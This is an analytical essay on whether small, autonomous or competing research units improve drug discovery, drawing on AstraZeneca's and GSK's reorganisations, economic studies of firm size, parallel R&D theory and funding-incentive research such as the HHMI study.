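*Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018) reports that the share of candidates getting from nomination to the end of Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–10 to 19% in 2012–16. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives an industry average of 6% and names Mene Pangalos, who ran the unit, as the source of the report. The report was therefore another self-assessment, though AstraZeneca deserves some credit for also publishing its failures.

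The 19% is hard to attribute to the new criteria, let alone to small units. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder cite averages of one year for preclinical testing and six and a half years for the three phases of trials. A candidate chosen at the start of 2012 would normally finish Phase III in the middle of 2019. The figure for 2012–16 must therefore come largely from the pass rates of different drugs at different stages, and most of those in Phase III had been chosen before 2011. The new criteria could have helped AstraZeneca decide which of these older drugs to continue, but not choose better targets for them.

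AstraZeneca had also withdrawn 34 clinical projects in 2010, leaving 92. If these were the weakest, the pass rate of the rest would rise even without its scientists getting better at finding drugs. A higher rate also does not necessarily mean more medicines, since 100 candidates at 4% and 21 at 19% both yield about four.

AstraZeneca made other changes at the same time. Eurofound (2010) records a plan to cut 8,000 jobs, with a net loss of 1,800 in research and development. In February 2012 the company announced changes affecting another 2,200 research positions, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *AstraZeneca's New Restructuring Initiatives To Drive Productivity And Support Innovation* (2012). It replaced its in-house neuroscience research with a "virtual" iMed of 40 to 50 scientists who would work through outside partners.

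A new chief executive, Pascal Soriot, simplified the structure again in 2013. Clinical Leader (2013) reports that he put Pangalos in charge of all small-molecule research up to Phase II. AstraZeneca had therefore begun to centralise before most of the period with the 19% success rate. In 2019 the company replaced Pangalos's organisation with two large research and development units, one for cancer and one for most other diseases. International Pharma reports that the two units shared basic science and technology, which the company would allocate centrally.

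Little of the improvement can be credited to the nine-unit structure. The shared criteria are a more likely cause, because they directly address the choice of projects, and a company with a single research division could use them just as well. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that AstraZeneca's data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a harder test. Shared criteria may also lead a company to miss good ideas, because an idea rated too low in one unit would face the same criteria in every other.

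### The designs compared

| Design | Unit size | Source of money | What earned rewards or credit | Who judged | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's BBC | Goodman hoped for 150 people at most | Flexible budgets from Pfizer | A buyer for the drug (planned) | Apparently Goodman; no boards | 2007–09 |
| Lilly's Chorus | 24 staff, later about 40 | Lilly, with a venture fund as a partner | A clear answer, positive or negative | Chorus advised; Lilly decided | From 2001; still running in 2016 |
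| AstraZeneca's iMeds | 40–50 in neuroscience; unclear elsewhere | One global research budget | Drugs with proof of concept | Portfolio Investment Board | 2010–13 in their first form |
| GSK's DPUs | 5–80 planned, often about 50 | Three-year funding | Milestones | Discovery Investment Board | From 2008; end date unclear |
| Roche's gRED and pRED | About 2,000 each in 2012 | Roche; gRED manages its own budget | Unclear | Their own heads, then Roche before Phase III | Since 2009 |

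## Do smaller or more independent research units discover more drugs?

None of these companies kept a comparison group when it reorganised, so a better test of small or independent units has to come from statistics on many companies. Economists have published many such statistics, but these usually measure the size of firms, not of the units inside them. Clancy writes in *The Size of Firms and the Nature of Innovation* that firm size is at best a rough stand-in for a firm's number of business units. A company with 3,000 scientists in sixty teams would look the same in most of the data as one with 3,000 in six departments.

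The question is open even for whole firms. Cohen, Lee and Sebastian say that decades of research have not settled where a large firm's advantage in innovation would come from. Some of the oldest evidence on drug research units is the most useful, because it draws on records that companies rarely share.

### Ten companies' internal records

Henderson and Cockburn (1996), in *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers*, used the internal records of ten American and European drug companies that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered up to 30 years, ending in 1990, and broke spending down by research programme, such as depression or anxiety. They counted the important patents each programme filed, then asked whether the count depended on the programme's own spending, the company's total research spending, or the number of programmes on which the company spent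 at least $500,000 a year, as Danzon and colleagues explain.

The study looked for *economies of scale*, the gains from doing more of one kind of research, and *economies of scope*, the gains from doing several kinds in the same company. A programme filed more patents if its company spent more on research overall and spread the money over more fields. It also benefited from related programmes in its own company and at competitors. Spending more on the programme itself brought no such advantage.

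Economists disagree about that last result. Danzon and colleagues report no returns to scale within a programme, whereas *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2009) reports that Henderson and Cockburn found them for both programmes and companies. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (1993), an earlier version of Henderson and Cockburn's paper, reports no *increasing* returns for either. That finding is consistent with constant returns, in which case doubling a programme's budget doubles its patents, and a company neither gains nor loses by splitting the programme in two. In all the accounts, a programme benefits from being part of a large and varied research organisation.

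Suppose a company divides a neurology centre of 300 people into six teams of 50. If the centre was productive because it was big, the six teams will produce less in total. If it was productive because of the company around it, they will produce as much as before, provided that they still share the screening machines and hear what the others have learned. On this evidence GSK could safely make its units small, but not isolated, and Vallance was right to worry about 38 silos. The result suggests that small units need not do worse than large ones, but it gives no reason to expect them to do better.

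Most of the ten companies in the study were large, so it provides little evidence about small firms. Danzon and colleagues point out that much of the variation came from companies growing over time. A company that grew between 1961 and 1990 also acquired better technology, which may be the real reason for its extra patents. Patents are also a doubtful measure of success. Arora and colleagues cite Nerkar's argument that scientists rewarded for patents may stay in fields that yield clusters of patents but no useful drugs.

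The records predate genomics and most of the biotechnology industry, but *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions* (2025) still cites the 1996 paper as evidence that larger research efforts are more productive.

DiMasi, Vernon and Grabowski (1995), in *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, surveyed 12 American companies and grouped them into three sizes by sales. The larger companies spent less on research per approved drug, and the savings seemed greatest in discovery and animal testing. Yamada had said that size impedes one part of that work, turning leads into candidates. He may still have been right, because a large company could save enough on shared screening to make up for being slow at that step.

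### Does experience help in clinical trials?

In a later paper, Cockburn and Henderson followed projects at the same ten companies from Phase I and recorded which ones led to an application for approval. According to Danzon and colleagues' summary, projects were more likely to reach an application at companies that worked in more fields and at companies that did more work in the drug's own field, but total spending on development made no difference.

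The benefit of working in more fields was no longer statistically significant after Cockburn and Henderson added *firm fixed effects*. These adjust for each company's average success rate, so that a permanent advantage, such as good management, isn't mistaken for an effect of diversity. Companies that worked in many fields may simply have been better run.

Danzon and colleagues studied the question with a much larger sample of 1,910 compounds that 961 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. Of these firms, 776 had three or fewer compounds in development, and only 22 had 25 or more. They measured a firm's experience by the number of compounds it had already had in the same phase, giving recent ones more weight, and estimated how a compound's chance of passing that phase changed with the firm's experience.

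| Phase | Chance of passing with one earlier compound | Chance of passing with much more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 94% | 90% (15 compounds) |
| Phase II | 69% | 81% (25 compounds) |
| Phase III | 51% | 81% (30 compounds) |

These rates are far above Chancellor's, partly because the database drew on public announcements and probably missed many early failures. The pattern in the rates is therefore more informative than their absolute levels. Almost any firm can run a small safety trial, but experienced firms seem to do better at large efficacy trials. This is consistent with how GSK and Roche both let research units run early trials and gave the large ones to a shared organisation.

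The pattern is also fragile, because the effect of experience was no longer significant when Danzon and colleagues added fixed effects for the 22 largest firms. Seven of the 22 had Phase III success rates that differed from those of smaller firms by 13 to 34 percentage points. Neither their experience nor their mix of diseases explained the difference, so some large firms were much better than others at something the study did not measure.

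The evidence on specialisation is even weaker. Danzon and colleagues found that firms focused on fewer disease areas were more likely to get a drug through Phase III, by 4.4 points for each standard deviation of focus. Cockburn and Henderson had found a benefit from diversity instead. Danzon and colleagues suggest that specialising may help the small and medium-sized firms that make up most of their sample. But their working paper, two years earlier, had found the benefit of focus in Phase II, along with a benefit from experience in the drug's disease area. In the published version, the benefit of focus appeared in Phase III and the benefit of disease experience was gone. Results that change this much between drafts are a poor basis for deciding how narrow to make a research unit.

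Danzon and colleagues also found that a drug was slightly more likely to pass Phase I if the whole industry had more experience in its disease area, which suggests that lessons about safety spread even between rival companies. In Phases II and III, more industry experience went with a lower chance of passing. They think that crowded fields may force companies to try harder targets, or that the FDA may expect more of a new drug when patients already have several to choose from.

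### Biotechs against established companies

GSK modelled its DPUs on biotechnology firms, so it matters whether biotechs are better at developing drugs. Trial success rates can't settle this, because they depend on both how good a firm's compounds are and how selective it is about testing them. Suppose a cautious firm and a bold firm have 100 compounds each. The cautious firm tests its best 20 and gets 8 approved, a success rate of 40%. The bold firm tests 50 and gets 12 approved, which is more drugs but a success rate of only 24%.

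Arora and colleagues tried to estimate quality and pickiness separately. They assumed that a firm begins human trials when a compound's chance of approval exceeds the cost of the trials divided by the value of an approved drug. If trials cost $12 million and the drug would be worth $100 million, the firm tests anything with a chance above 12%. To separate the two influences, they used factors that should affect a drug's value but not whether it works, such as the number of competing companies in its market. They studied 3,311 projects that entered animal testing in the United States between 1980 and 1994, and followed them until 2005.

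| Type of firm | Firms | Projects | Estimated share entering human trials | Estimated chance of success | Lowest chance at which the firm would start trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established drug companies | 31 | 1,512 | 57% | 27% | 13% |
| Biotechs founded before 1988 | 123 | 1,031 | 44% | 19% | 11% |
| Later biotechs | 101 | 556 | 30% | 7% | 3% |
| Other, smaller drug companies | 74 | 212 | 55% | 43% | 31% |

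The biotechs took fewer compounds into trials. Their standards were no higher, so they apparently had fewer good compounds to test. The later biotechs would test a compound with only a 3% chance of success. Arora and colleagues offer three explanations: biotechs may be less innovative, their products may face higher regulatory hurdles, or their managers may have reasons to test weak compounds. They cite Guedj and Scharfstein, who found that biotech start-ups tend to move drugs into Phase II that later fail.

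Being small doesn't seem to reduce a drug company's chance of success. The smaller companies had the highest estimated chance, though they did less research than the others and concentrated on a limited range of diseases. When Arora and colleagues simulated a large increase in the number of projects a firm runs (46, one standard deviation), the chance of success rose by no more than one percentage point for any type of firm. The type of firm mattered much more than the amount of research it did.

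These results are evidence against the idea that imitating a biotech will by itself produce better drugs. But they cover only development, which Arora and colleagues concede is arguably the stage that most favours established companies. Biotechs may be more valuable earlier, by pursuing ideas that nobody else would try.

Another problem is that the database listed every firm under its 2002 name. If a large company bought a biotech in the 1990s, the biotech's projects count as the large company's. Buyers presumably preferred biotechs with good drugs. The database that Danzon and colleagues used also reassigned drugs after mergers, although they expected the effect to be small.

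Arora and colleagues found that the more projects a firm had started against a disease, the worse its compounds for that disease appeared to be. They think this is largely an artefact, so it is weak evidence for small units. A company that tests five compounds for the same disease will probably sell only the best one, and the other four count as failures even if they work. Any company that funds parallel research will look inefficient by this measure, because it starts projects that it doesn't expect to finish.

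### Does size matter at all?

In 2013, Ringel and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group examined this question directly, using 842 molecules from 416 companies, according to *R&D productivity* (2014), an article by the European industry association EFPIA. The Scientist reported that a company's research spending did not predict whether its molecule would reach the market, and neither did its location, the type of target or the disease area. The disease-area result is surprising because Danzon and colleagues had found that drugs for the nervous system were 22 percentage points less likely than average to pass Phase III, while hormonal drugs were 21 points more likely.

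Success did correlate with patents, publications and citations per dollar of research spending, the experience of a company's leaders, and attention to the return on investment. It correlated most strongly with a willingness to stop projects. Ringel and colleagues believed many companies knowingly advance compounds with poor prospects.

Derek Lowe, who writes the blog *In the Pipeline*, suspected that the reasoning was circular, because a company's success is easily credited to good judgement when the only sign of that judgement is the success. His objection applies less to publications, which anyone can count before a drug succeeds or fails, than to the willingness to stop projects. Stopping projects can raise a success rate without producing more drugs, as it may have at AstraZeneca. The consultants also make their living advising managers on such decisions. Still, Lowe agreed with them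 that researchers often carry on with a doomed project because they have already come so far, and Lilly's X32 is a good example.

*The Development of Firm Size and Innovativeness in the Pharmaceutical industry* (Backfisch, 2018) found that small firms' share of both projects and new drugs rose between 1989 and 2010. This rise is one reason so many people believe that small firms are more productive. But small firms produced more drugs mainly because they attempted more projects. Their success rate was the lowest of any size group, and they abandoned the largest share of projects before human trials.

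Munos (2009), who worked at Eli Lilly, compiled a record of about 1,200 new drugs approved since 1950, which advocates of small firms have used to support their case. But according to Lowe, in *How strong is the correlation between company size and research productivity*, Munos himself warned that the numbers of large and small companies had changed so much that it was too soon to tell whether size and output were really correlated. Backfisch adds a warning from the economist Zvi Griliches that small firms that fail early never get into the samples, so the survivors make small firms look more productive than they are.

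The evidence doesn't show that either large or small firms are generally better at finding drugs. Individual companies differ widely, but size explains little of the difference.

### What is known about autonomy

Autonomy is harder to measure than size, and much of the case for it rests on opinion within the industry. Douglas, Narayanan and colleagues (2010), in *The case for entrepreneurship in R&D in the pharmaceutical industry*, interviewed 26 current and former heads of research at drug and biotechnology companies about what encourages entrepreneurial behaviour. The interviewees' views are useful, but they don't show whether autonomous units discover more drugs.

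A good test would compare biotechs that large companies bought and left alone with biotechs they bought and absorbed. None of the studies described here does that, and the comparison is difficult because some databases relabel a biotech's projects after its sale. Even with good data, it would be unfair if buyers leave alone the laboratories they already admire, as Roche did with Genentech.

Alliances are the nearest substitute, because a small firm that licenses its drug to a large company stays independent, as GSK's outside partners did, but gets the large company's money and experience. Danzon and colleagues found that drugs in alliances were 9 percentage points more likely to pass Phase II and 14 points more likely to pass Phase III. In Phase II, a small firm's drug did about as well as the average drug if the firm developed it alone, and 13 points better with a large company as its partner.

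Arora and colleagues point out that large companies often sign marketing deals for drugs that already look successful, so the success may cause the alliance rather than result from it. When they counted only licences signed before human trials, licensed compounds did not do significantly better or worse than compounds that stayed in-house. They also cite a study by Guedj, which found that projects were more likely to fail when large companies paid for them and biotechs developed them. Together, these studies give no clear reason to think that independence improves or harms a drug's chances.

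The most interesting evidence concerns scientists' freedom to take part in research outside their company. From the late 1970s, large drug companies slowly began to base their research on theories about the biology of disease, and they allowed or even encouraged their scientists to publish. Earlier studies had found that the companies that did so became substantially more productive, so Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999), in *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery*, asked why the others took so long to follow.

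They used publications by company scientists from 1980 to 1993 as their measure. The companies that published most were largely those that had already published a lot at the start, and their lead took more than ten years to fade. The approach produced results earliest in fields such as heart disease, and companies that earned more of their sales in such fields adopted it faster. In interviews, people in the industry also stressed the power of whoever "owned" each disease area. A manager whose own drugs did not need the new biology had little reason to support it.

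Publishing gave scientists some independence, but companies also used publications to monitor and motivate them. A biologist in such a company competes with people outside it for standing, and her success doesn't reduce her colleagues' budgets.

This may be part of what the economists could not measure when they found that some large companies did much better than others. It also resembles CHEManager's explanation of Genentech's success, that its scientists worked out the biology of a disease before choosing a target. Cause and effect are uncertain here too, because a company with excellent scientists will publish more and probably find more drugs whatever its rules are. But this research compares companies by what their scientists did, which can't be learned from a company's size or organisation chart.

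### Why a reorganisation can look like a success

A comparison of a company's output before and after it creates small units is biased in favour of the reform, because companies tend to reorganise when they are doing badly.

Suppose a company's research yields an average of four approvals every five years, and the number varies only by luck. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, it will get two approvals or fewer in about 24% of five-year periods. If the board reorganises research after each of these bad periods, the company will have averaged about 1.5 approvals in the five years before a reorganisation and will average 4 in the five years after it. Output will appear to have more than doubled even though the reorganisation did nothing, an effect statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

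The reforms at GSK, Pfizer, Lilly and AstraZeneca all came in a bad period for the industry. Research spending had been rising and approvals falling since 1996 (Cockburn 2007, *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?*), so some recovery was likely whatever the companies did. The long delay between research and approval makes it even easier to credit the reforms with too much of that recovery.

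Looking at many reorganisations together should average out some of the luck. Munos found that companies' output of new drugs had stayed essentially constant since 1950 despite their attempts to raise it. This is discouraging but not conclusive, because drugs may have become harder to find and the reforms may have prevented a decline.

The proper remedy is a comparison group. A company could move some units to the new structure and leave the others as they were, choosing at random so that the weakest units don't all end up in one group. GSK planned a rough version of this, comparing DPUs inside and outside the CEDDs, before it merged the CEDDs and they ceased to exist as separate units.

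But even a careful experiment could easily miss the effect on approvals. Suppose each programme has Chancellor's 6.7% chance of approval under the old structure and twice that chance under the new one, which would be an extraordinary improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 310 programmes under each structure. GSK had only 82 new compounds in trials in 2003. A single company would therefore have to use earlier and less reliable results, such as whether programmes pass Phase I. Several companies could pool their programmes, but they would have to agree on what counts as a small or autonomous unit and keep the structures unchanged for more than a decade.

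### Competition for funds

None of these studies tests whether making research units compete for money helps. Henderson and Cockburn's results concern how much each programme spent, not how it won the money. Their paper *Racing to Invest?* uses the same ten companies' records to examine competition between companies to discover a drug first, not competition between units that share a budget.

To isolate the effect of internal competition, a researcher would need to compare two groups of units with the same size and freedom to choose projects, where the units in only one group competed with each other for funding. GSK's reorganisation doesn't allow this comparison because it changed size, freedom and competition together. Pfizer's federation, which had no regular contest for funding, would have been a useful contrast if it had lasted.

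## When does it pay to fund rival teams?

Economists can use theory to separate the value of having several teams from the value of making them compete, which they can't do with drug companies' records. Their work on this began with the rival aircraft and missile projects that the United States paid for during the Cold War.

### Start several projects and choose later

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, used a mathematical model to study how many competing projects the US Air Force should fund. He favoured parallel projects early in a programme, while they are cheap. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system. Drug research fits this description well, since late trials cost about ten times as much as early tests, by Harvard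 Business Review's estimate.

In 1961 Nelson illustrated the argument with an imaginary fighter aircraft, and *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the calculation. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and costs $10 million. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to develop. A poor design takes another 50 months and $100 million. The Air Force develops a poor design only if it hasn't found a good one. The table gives the average results of several plans, and its final column adds Nelson's assumed cost of delay, $1 million a month.

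| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one at a time | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

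Building two prototypes is cheaper than building one, as well as faster. The second costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, and a good design saves $50 million later. By the fourth prototype, the increase in that chance is too small to justify the cost.

The last row comes from Scherer's objection that Nelson compared only projects that start together. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first is poor, it spends less but waits longer. On these figures, building prototypes one at a time is better than building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000.

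A funder can also combine the two methods. Scherer gives an example in which each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants to be 95% sure of getting at least one. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the next five, and stops as soon as one succeeds. In general, he finds that more parallel projects are worth funding when success is more valuable and when each project is less likely to work.

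Choosing early is risky because early rankings can be badly wrong. During the Second World War, the American authorities initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and expected each to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge looked like one of the two best methods in December 1941, but less than a year later the authorities cancelled its production plant because the method had proved intractable.

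### How similar are the teams?

In his example, Nelson treats the prototypes as independent, so a poor result for one doesn't make a poor result for another more likely. But research teams inside one company often read the same papers and believe the same theory of a disease, so they may fail together.

Suppose a company funds two teams, each with a chance *p* = 0.2 of success. Let *r* be the correlation between their results, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if the teams always succeed or fail together. The chance that both fail is (1 − *p*)² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that at least one succeeds is

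1 − [(1 − *p*)² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)].

Two results would have a correlation of 0.5 if a single shared fact, such as whether a certain protein causes the disease, decided both of them half the time and they were otherwise independent.

The company could instead pool the two budgets in one team. The last column below gives the chance of success that team would have to exceed for pooling to be the better choice. Each small team has a 20% chance.

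| Correlation | Chance that at least one team succeeds | What the pooled team needs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 40% | More than double a small team's chance |
| 0 | 36% | A gain of more than 16 points |
| 0.5 | 28% | A gain of more than 8 points |
| 1 | 20% | Any gain at all |

The case for separate teams is strongest in the first row. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that in basic research there is sometimes only one right way to solve a problem, and nobody knows in advance which it is. If one team has found it, a team on another route must fail. More generally, they argue that parallel research is wasteful only if the advantages of working on a larger scale outweigh the benefits of diversification.

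A pooled team could meet the test if the work needs an expensive instrument or several kinds of specialist that neither small team can afford. It probably won't if the small teams already have what they need and the extra money would only buy more of the same. The correlation matters just as much. Roche's two Alzheimer's drugs shared a mechanism, so they were probably close to the bottom row. Its two myeloma antibodies were probably higher up because they had different targets.

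A third possibility is to keep the teams separate but have them share what they learn. Henderson and Cockburn's data suggest that drug programmes benefit from related work nearby. Suppose that sharing raises each team's chance of success from 20% to 25%. If their results stay independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 36% to 44%. But the teams may also start to think alike. If the correlation between their results rises to 0.5, the chance falls to 34%, slightly below the 36% without sharing. With these numbers, sharing helps as long as the correlation stays below about 0.4. It is therefore safer for teams to share tools and failed experiments than to agree on what to try next.

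### Do the teams have to be rivals?

This arithmetic holds whether or not the teams compete. Two independent teams have a 36% chance of at least one success even if both have guaranteed budgets and people are promoted regardless of which team succeeds. Competition is worth adding only if it makes people work better or moves money to better projects.

Competition can reduce the benefit of having two teams, because it affects which projects they choose. Dasgupta and Maskin found that research units in a winner-takes-all race choose projects that are too similar and too risky.

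A simple example shows why rival teams don't differ enough in the routes they choose. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the company, which pays that sum as a prize, split equally if both teams succeed. Each team again has a 20% chance. If they follow the same route and so succeed or fail together, each expects to win 10. If they follow independent routes, each expects to win 18. The company's expected benefit rises by 16, from 20 to 36, but a team that switches to an independent route gains only 8.

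Now suppose that switching to an independent route would cost one team 10. The company would gain 16, so it should want the team to switch. But the team would gain only 8, less than the cost of switching, so it stays on its current route. The other 8 would go to its rival, which would win alone more often.

Dasgupta and Maskin had separate firms and laboratories in mind, and a company has remedies that a market lacks. A head of research can assign different routes to the teams or pay the cost of switching, and she also decides how many teams there are. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* attributes part of the waste in competitive research to too many firms entering the race, and distinguishes this from useful duplication, which raises the chance of success. A company can avoid excessive entry by not creating the extra teams.

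GSK's contest was also far from winner-takes-all. Most DPUs kept roughly the same budget after the 2011 review, and they worked on different problems, so they had little reason to all choose the same approach. That risk is greater when a company puts several teams on one problem and promises a large reward to the first to solve it.

### Can managers recognise a winner?

The best-known argument for internal competition comes from Stein (1997), *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*. Stein pointed out that managers at a company's headquarters have control over its projects that a bank does not have over its borrowers, so they can take money from one project and give it to another. He called this "winner-picking". It can make the company more valuable even when the company can't raise more money overall.

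In research, however, a company that closes one team to enlarge another gives up a hedge. Suppose one team has a 30% chance of success, another has 10%, and their results are independent. If the company keeps both, the chance of at least one success is 37%. Suppose that doubling a team's budget raises its chance by half, to 45% for the strong team or 15% for the weak one. A manager who always recognises the strong team should close the other, since 45% is better than 37%. But a manager who is right only 60% of the time would reduce the overall chance to 33% by closing a team. Closing one improves the odds only if the manager identifies the strong team more than 73% of the time.

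This changes when the company reaches the expensive trials. If it can afford to continue only one of the two projects, it has to choose, and any judgement better than chance helps. Picking winners is therefore more useful late in development than early, and managers also have better evidence by then.

Stein's model implies that internal markets may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects. GSK's board, by contrast, had to judge 38 units spread across many diseases.

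*Firm Boundaries Matter* (2014) provides some evidence on how well winner-picking works in research. It starts from the idea that novel projects are especially hard for outsiders to judge because the researchers know much more about them. It compares firms that conglomerates bought in diversifying mergers with firms whose planned mergers fell through. This comparison is better than most because a buyer had wanted both groups. The acquired firms went on to produce fewer and less novel innovations, as measured by patents.

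The decline was larger when the buyer moved money between its divisions more actively. It happened mainly because the inventors who stayed became less productive, not because others left. According to *Firm Boundaries Matter*, conglomerates with more novel research also tended to let divisions control their own research budgets. These results are evidence against winner-picking in research, but they are based on patent data, and a conglomerate's businesses are usually less closely related than a drug company's.

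The evidence in favour of internal markets comes from the financial crisis of 2007–08, when outside funding became very expensive. Companies that could move money between their own businesses were better protected. *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation* estimates that this offset 16% to 30% of the stress relative to companies with no internal market. That is a good reason to keep several businesses in one company during a crisis, but it is little evidence that managers can tell which of two research teams is closer to a discovery.

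### Why money may go to the weak

Stein's argument assumes that executives at headquarters want to put money where it will produce most. Even selfish executives may want this, because a chief executive who likes running a big company will usually prefer a valuable one. If that were all that mattered, diversified companies should do well. But Brusco and Panunzi (2005) contrast his model with evidence that such companies trade at a discount on the stock market, though other economists dispute what causes it.

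Stein later developed an opposing model with Scharfstein in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000). In it, a company has two divisions, one strong and one weak, and each division's head can spend time on productive work or on making himself more attractive to other employers. The head of the weak division loses less by neglecting his work, because the work produces less. He therefore spends more time on his outside prospects, and the chief executive has to offer him more to stay.

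The chief executive could pay the head of the weak division a higher salary. But she is an employee too, and would rather keep the cash for her own purposes. Since division heads like to run large divisions, she gives him a bigger research or investment budget instead. The strong division ends up subsidising the weak one, which Scharfstein and Stein call a kind of "socialism". They expect the problem to be worst when the divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has little personal stake in the company's results. A large difference in strength is also when moving money to the stronger division would do the most good.

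Barron's complaint that GSK had shared out its money too evenly fits this model, but equal budgets also make sense if managers can't tell which teams are best, because an even split spreads the risk most widely. An outsider who sees similar budgets can't tell whether the managers gave in to pressure or didn't know which teams to back.

### Why researchers need permission to fail

Competition can also change what researchers try. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, studied this with a model of one researcher over two periods. In each period she can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or do no work. The new method looks worse than the conventional one at first, but if it succeeds in the first period, it looks better and she can use it again in the second.

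Suppose the conventional method works half the time, and the new method has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. If the researcher uses the conventional method twice, she can expect 1.0 success. If she tries the new method first, she can expect 0.35 successes in the first period. In the second period, she repeats the new method if it worked and returns to the conventional one if it didn't, so she can expect 0.675 successes. The total is 1.025, so the company should want her to experiment.

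But suppose the company closes her project after any failure in the first period. The conventional method then gives 0.5 successes in the first period and 0.25 in the second, or 0.75 in total. The new method gives only 0.70, because if it fails in the first period, she has no second period in which to recover. The threat of closure therefore makes the conventional method better for her, and she never finds out whether the new one works.

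Manso concludes that a company that wants its researchers to explore should tolerate or even reward early failure, and pay well for long-term success. A researcher who fails at first and succeeds later should earn more than one who does the reverse. Researchers also need prompt feedback, so that they can abandon bad ideas, and a promise that the company won't change the terms after a disappointing start.

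He accepts that the threat of closure can help by discouraging shirking. If shirking is the main danger, a company may even want to close projects sooner than their results justify. But it should keep some projects going longer than their results justify if the main danger is that researchers will stick to familiar methods. Scientists who came back to GSK for the freedom to pursue their own ideas probably needed less of the threat than a model that assumes reluctant workers would suggest.

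Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment in which people chose between refining a known approach and exploring others. Participants innovated more and performed better under a scheme that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than under ordinary performance pay. The scheme also did better than a fixed wage, so the later reward mattered as well as the protection from failure.

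Manso observes that founders of venture-backed firms typically get no reward for early successes and earn most of their money when investors sell the firm or list it on the stock market. GSK modelled its DPUs on such firms but offered cash for milestones within the three-year cycle, which gave scientists a reason to prefer projects that would progress quickly.

Even an explicit promise to tolerate failure may not be enough to make a team take risks. Manso describes how Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and set the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the experiments failed. The team's leader said they were trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank, and "if we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%. Manso does approve of the bank's decision to pay for the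 experiments from a central fund, so that a failure didn't reduce the budget of the division that hosted it.

### Long and short funding for scientists

The best test of these ideas comes from academic biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists under two American funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research in the country, typically gave grants of three to five years for a specific project and did not readily renew them after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit, appointed scientists for about five years and usually renewed their appointments at least once. It funded "people, not projects", so scientists could drop an idea without asking permission.

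The difference matters to scientists with unusual ideas. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong results in time. It worked, and he shared a Nobel prize for it in 2007. This one success doesn't show that the reviewers usually judged badly.

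Azoulay and colleagues began with 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI chose people who were already outstanding, they compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended heavily on grants such as those from the NIH. They dropped people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before their appointment, and compared how much each group's output changed.

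| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the top 5% by citations | 55% more |
| Papers among the top 1% by citations | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than any of the scientist's earlier work | 35% more |
| Overlap between the topics of earlier and later papers | About 10% lower |

The HHMI scientists had more failures as well as more successes. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well, those scientists should have had fewer failures. Together with their larger change of topic, this suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

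The two groups' output stayed about the same for three years after the appointments and began to diverge only after four or five years. A board that reviewed the HHMI scientists on GSK's three-year schedule would have found almost no benefit from the extra freedom.

HHMI still ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second, about 39% in total. By comparison, GSK closed only three of its 38 units at its 2011 review. HHMI's first decision depended little on what a scientist had achieved since joining, but the second depended on it much more. HHMI gave the scientists it dropped two more years of funding, which let them look for other money without closing their laboratories.

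The study can't separate the effects of long funding, freedom to change projects and detailed feedback, because HHMI provided them together. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH. Its reviewers may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The results support judging researchers later and more leniently at first, but they don't show that a funder should avoid competition altogether, because scientists had to compete to get into either group.

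### When competition should help

A company can justify parallel research if outcomes are uncertain, early work is cheap and the teams would fail for different reasons. Making those teams compete for money should help only under further conditions:

- Useful evidence about each team's work arrives before the review does. In the HHMI study this took at least four years.
- The judges can interpret that evidence well enough to make up for the chance of closing a good team. This is easier when the projects are few and similar.
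- The winner can do something valuable with the extra money, beyond more of the same.
- The judges are willing to take money from a weak unit, even if its head is influential or threatens to leave.
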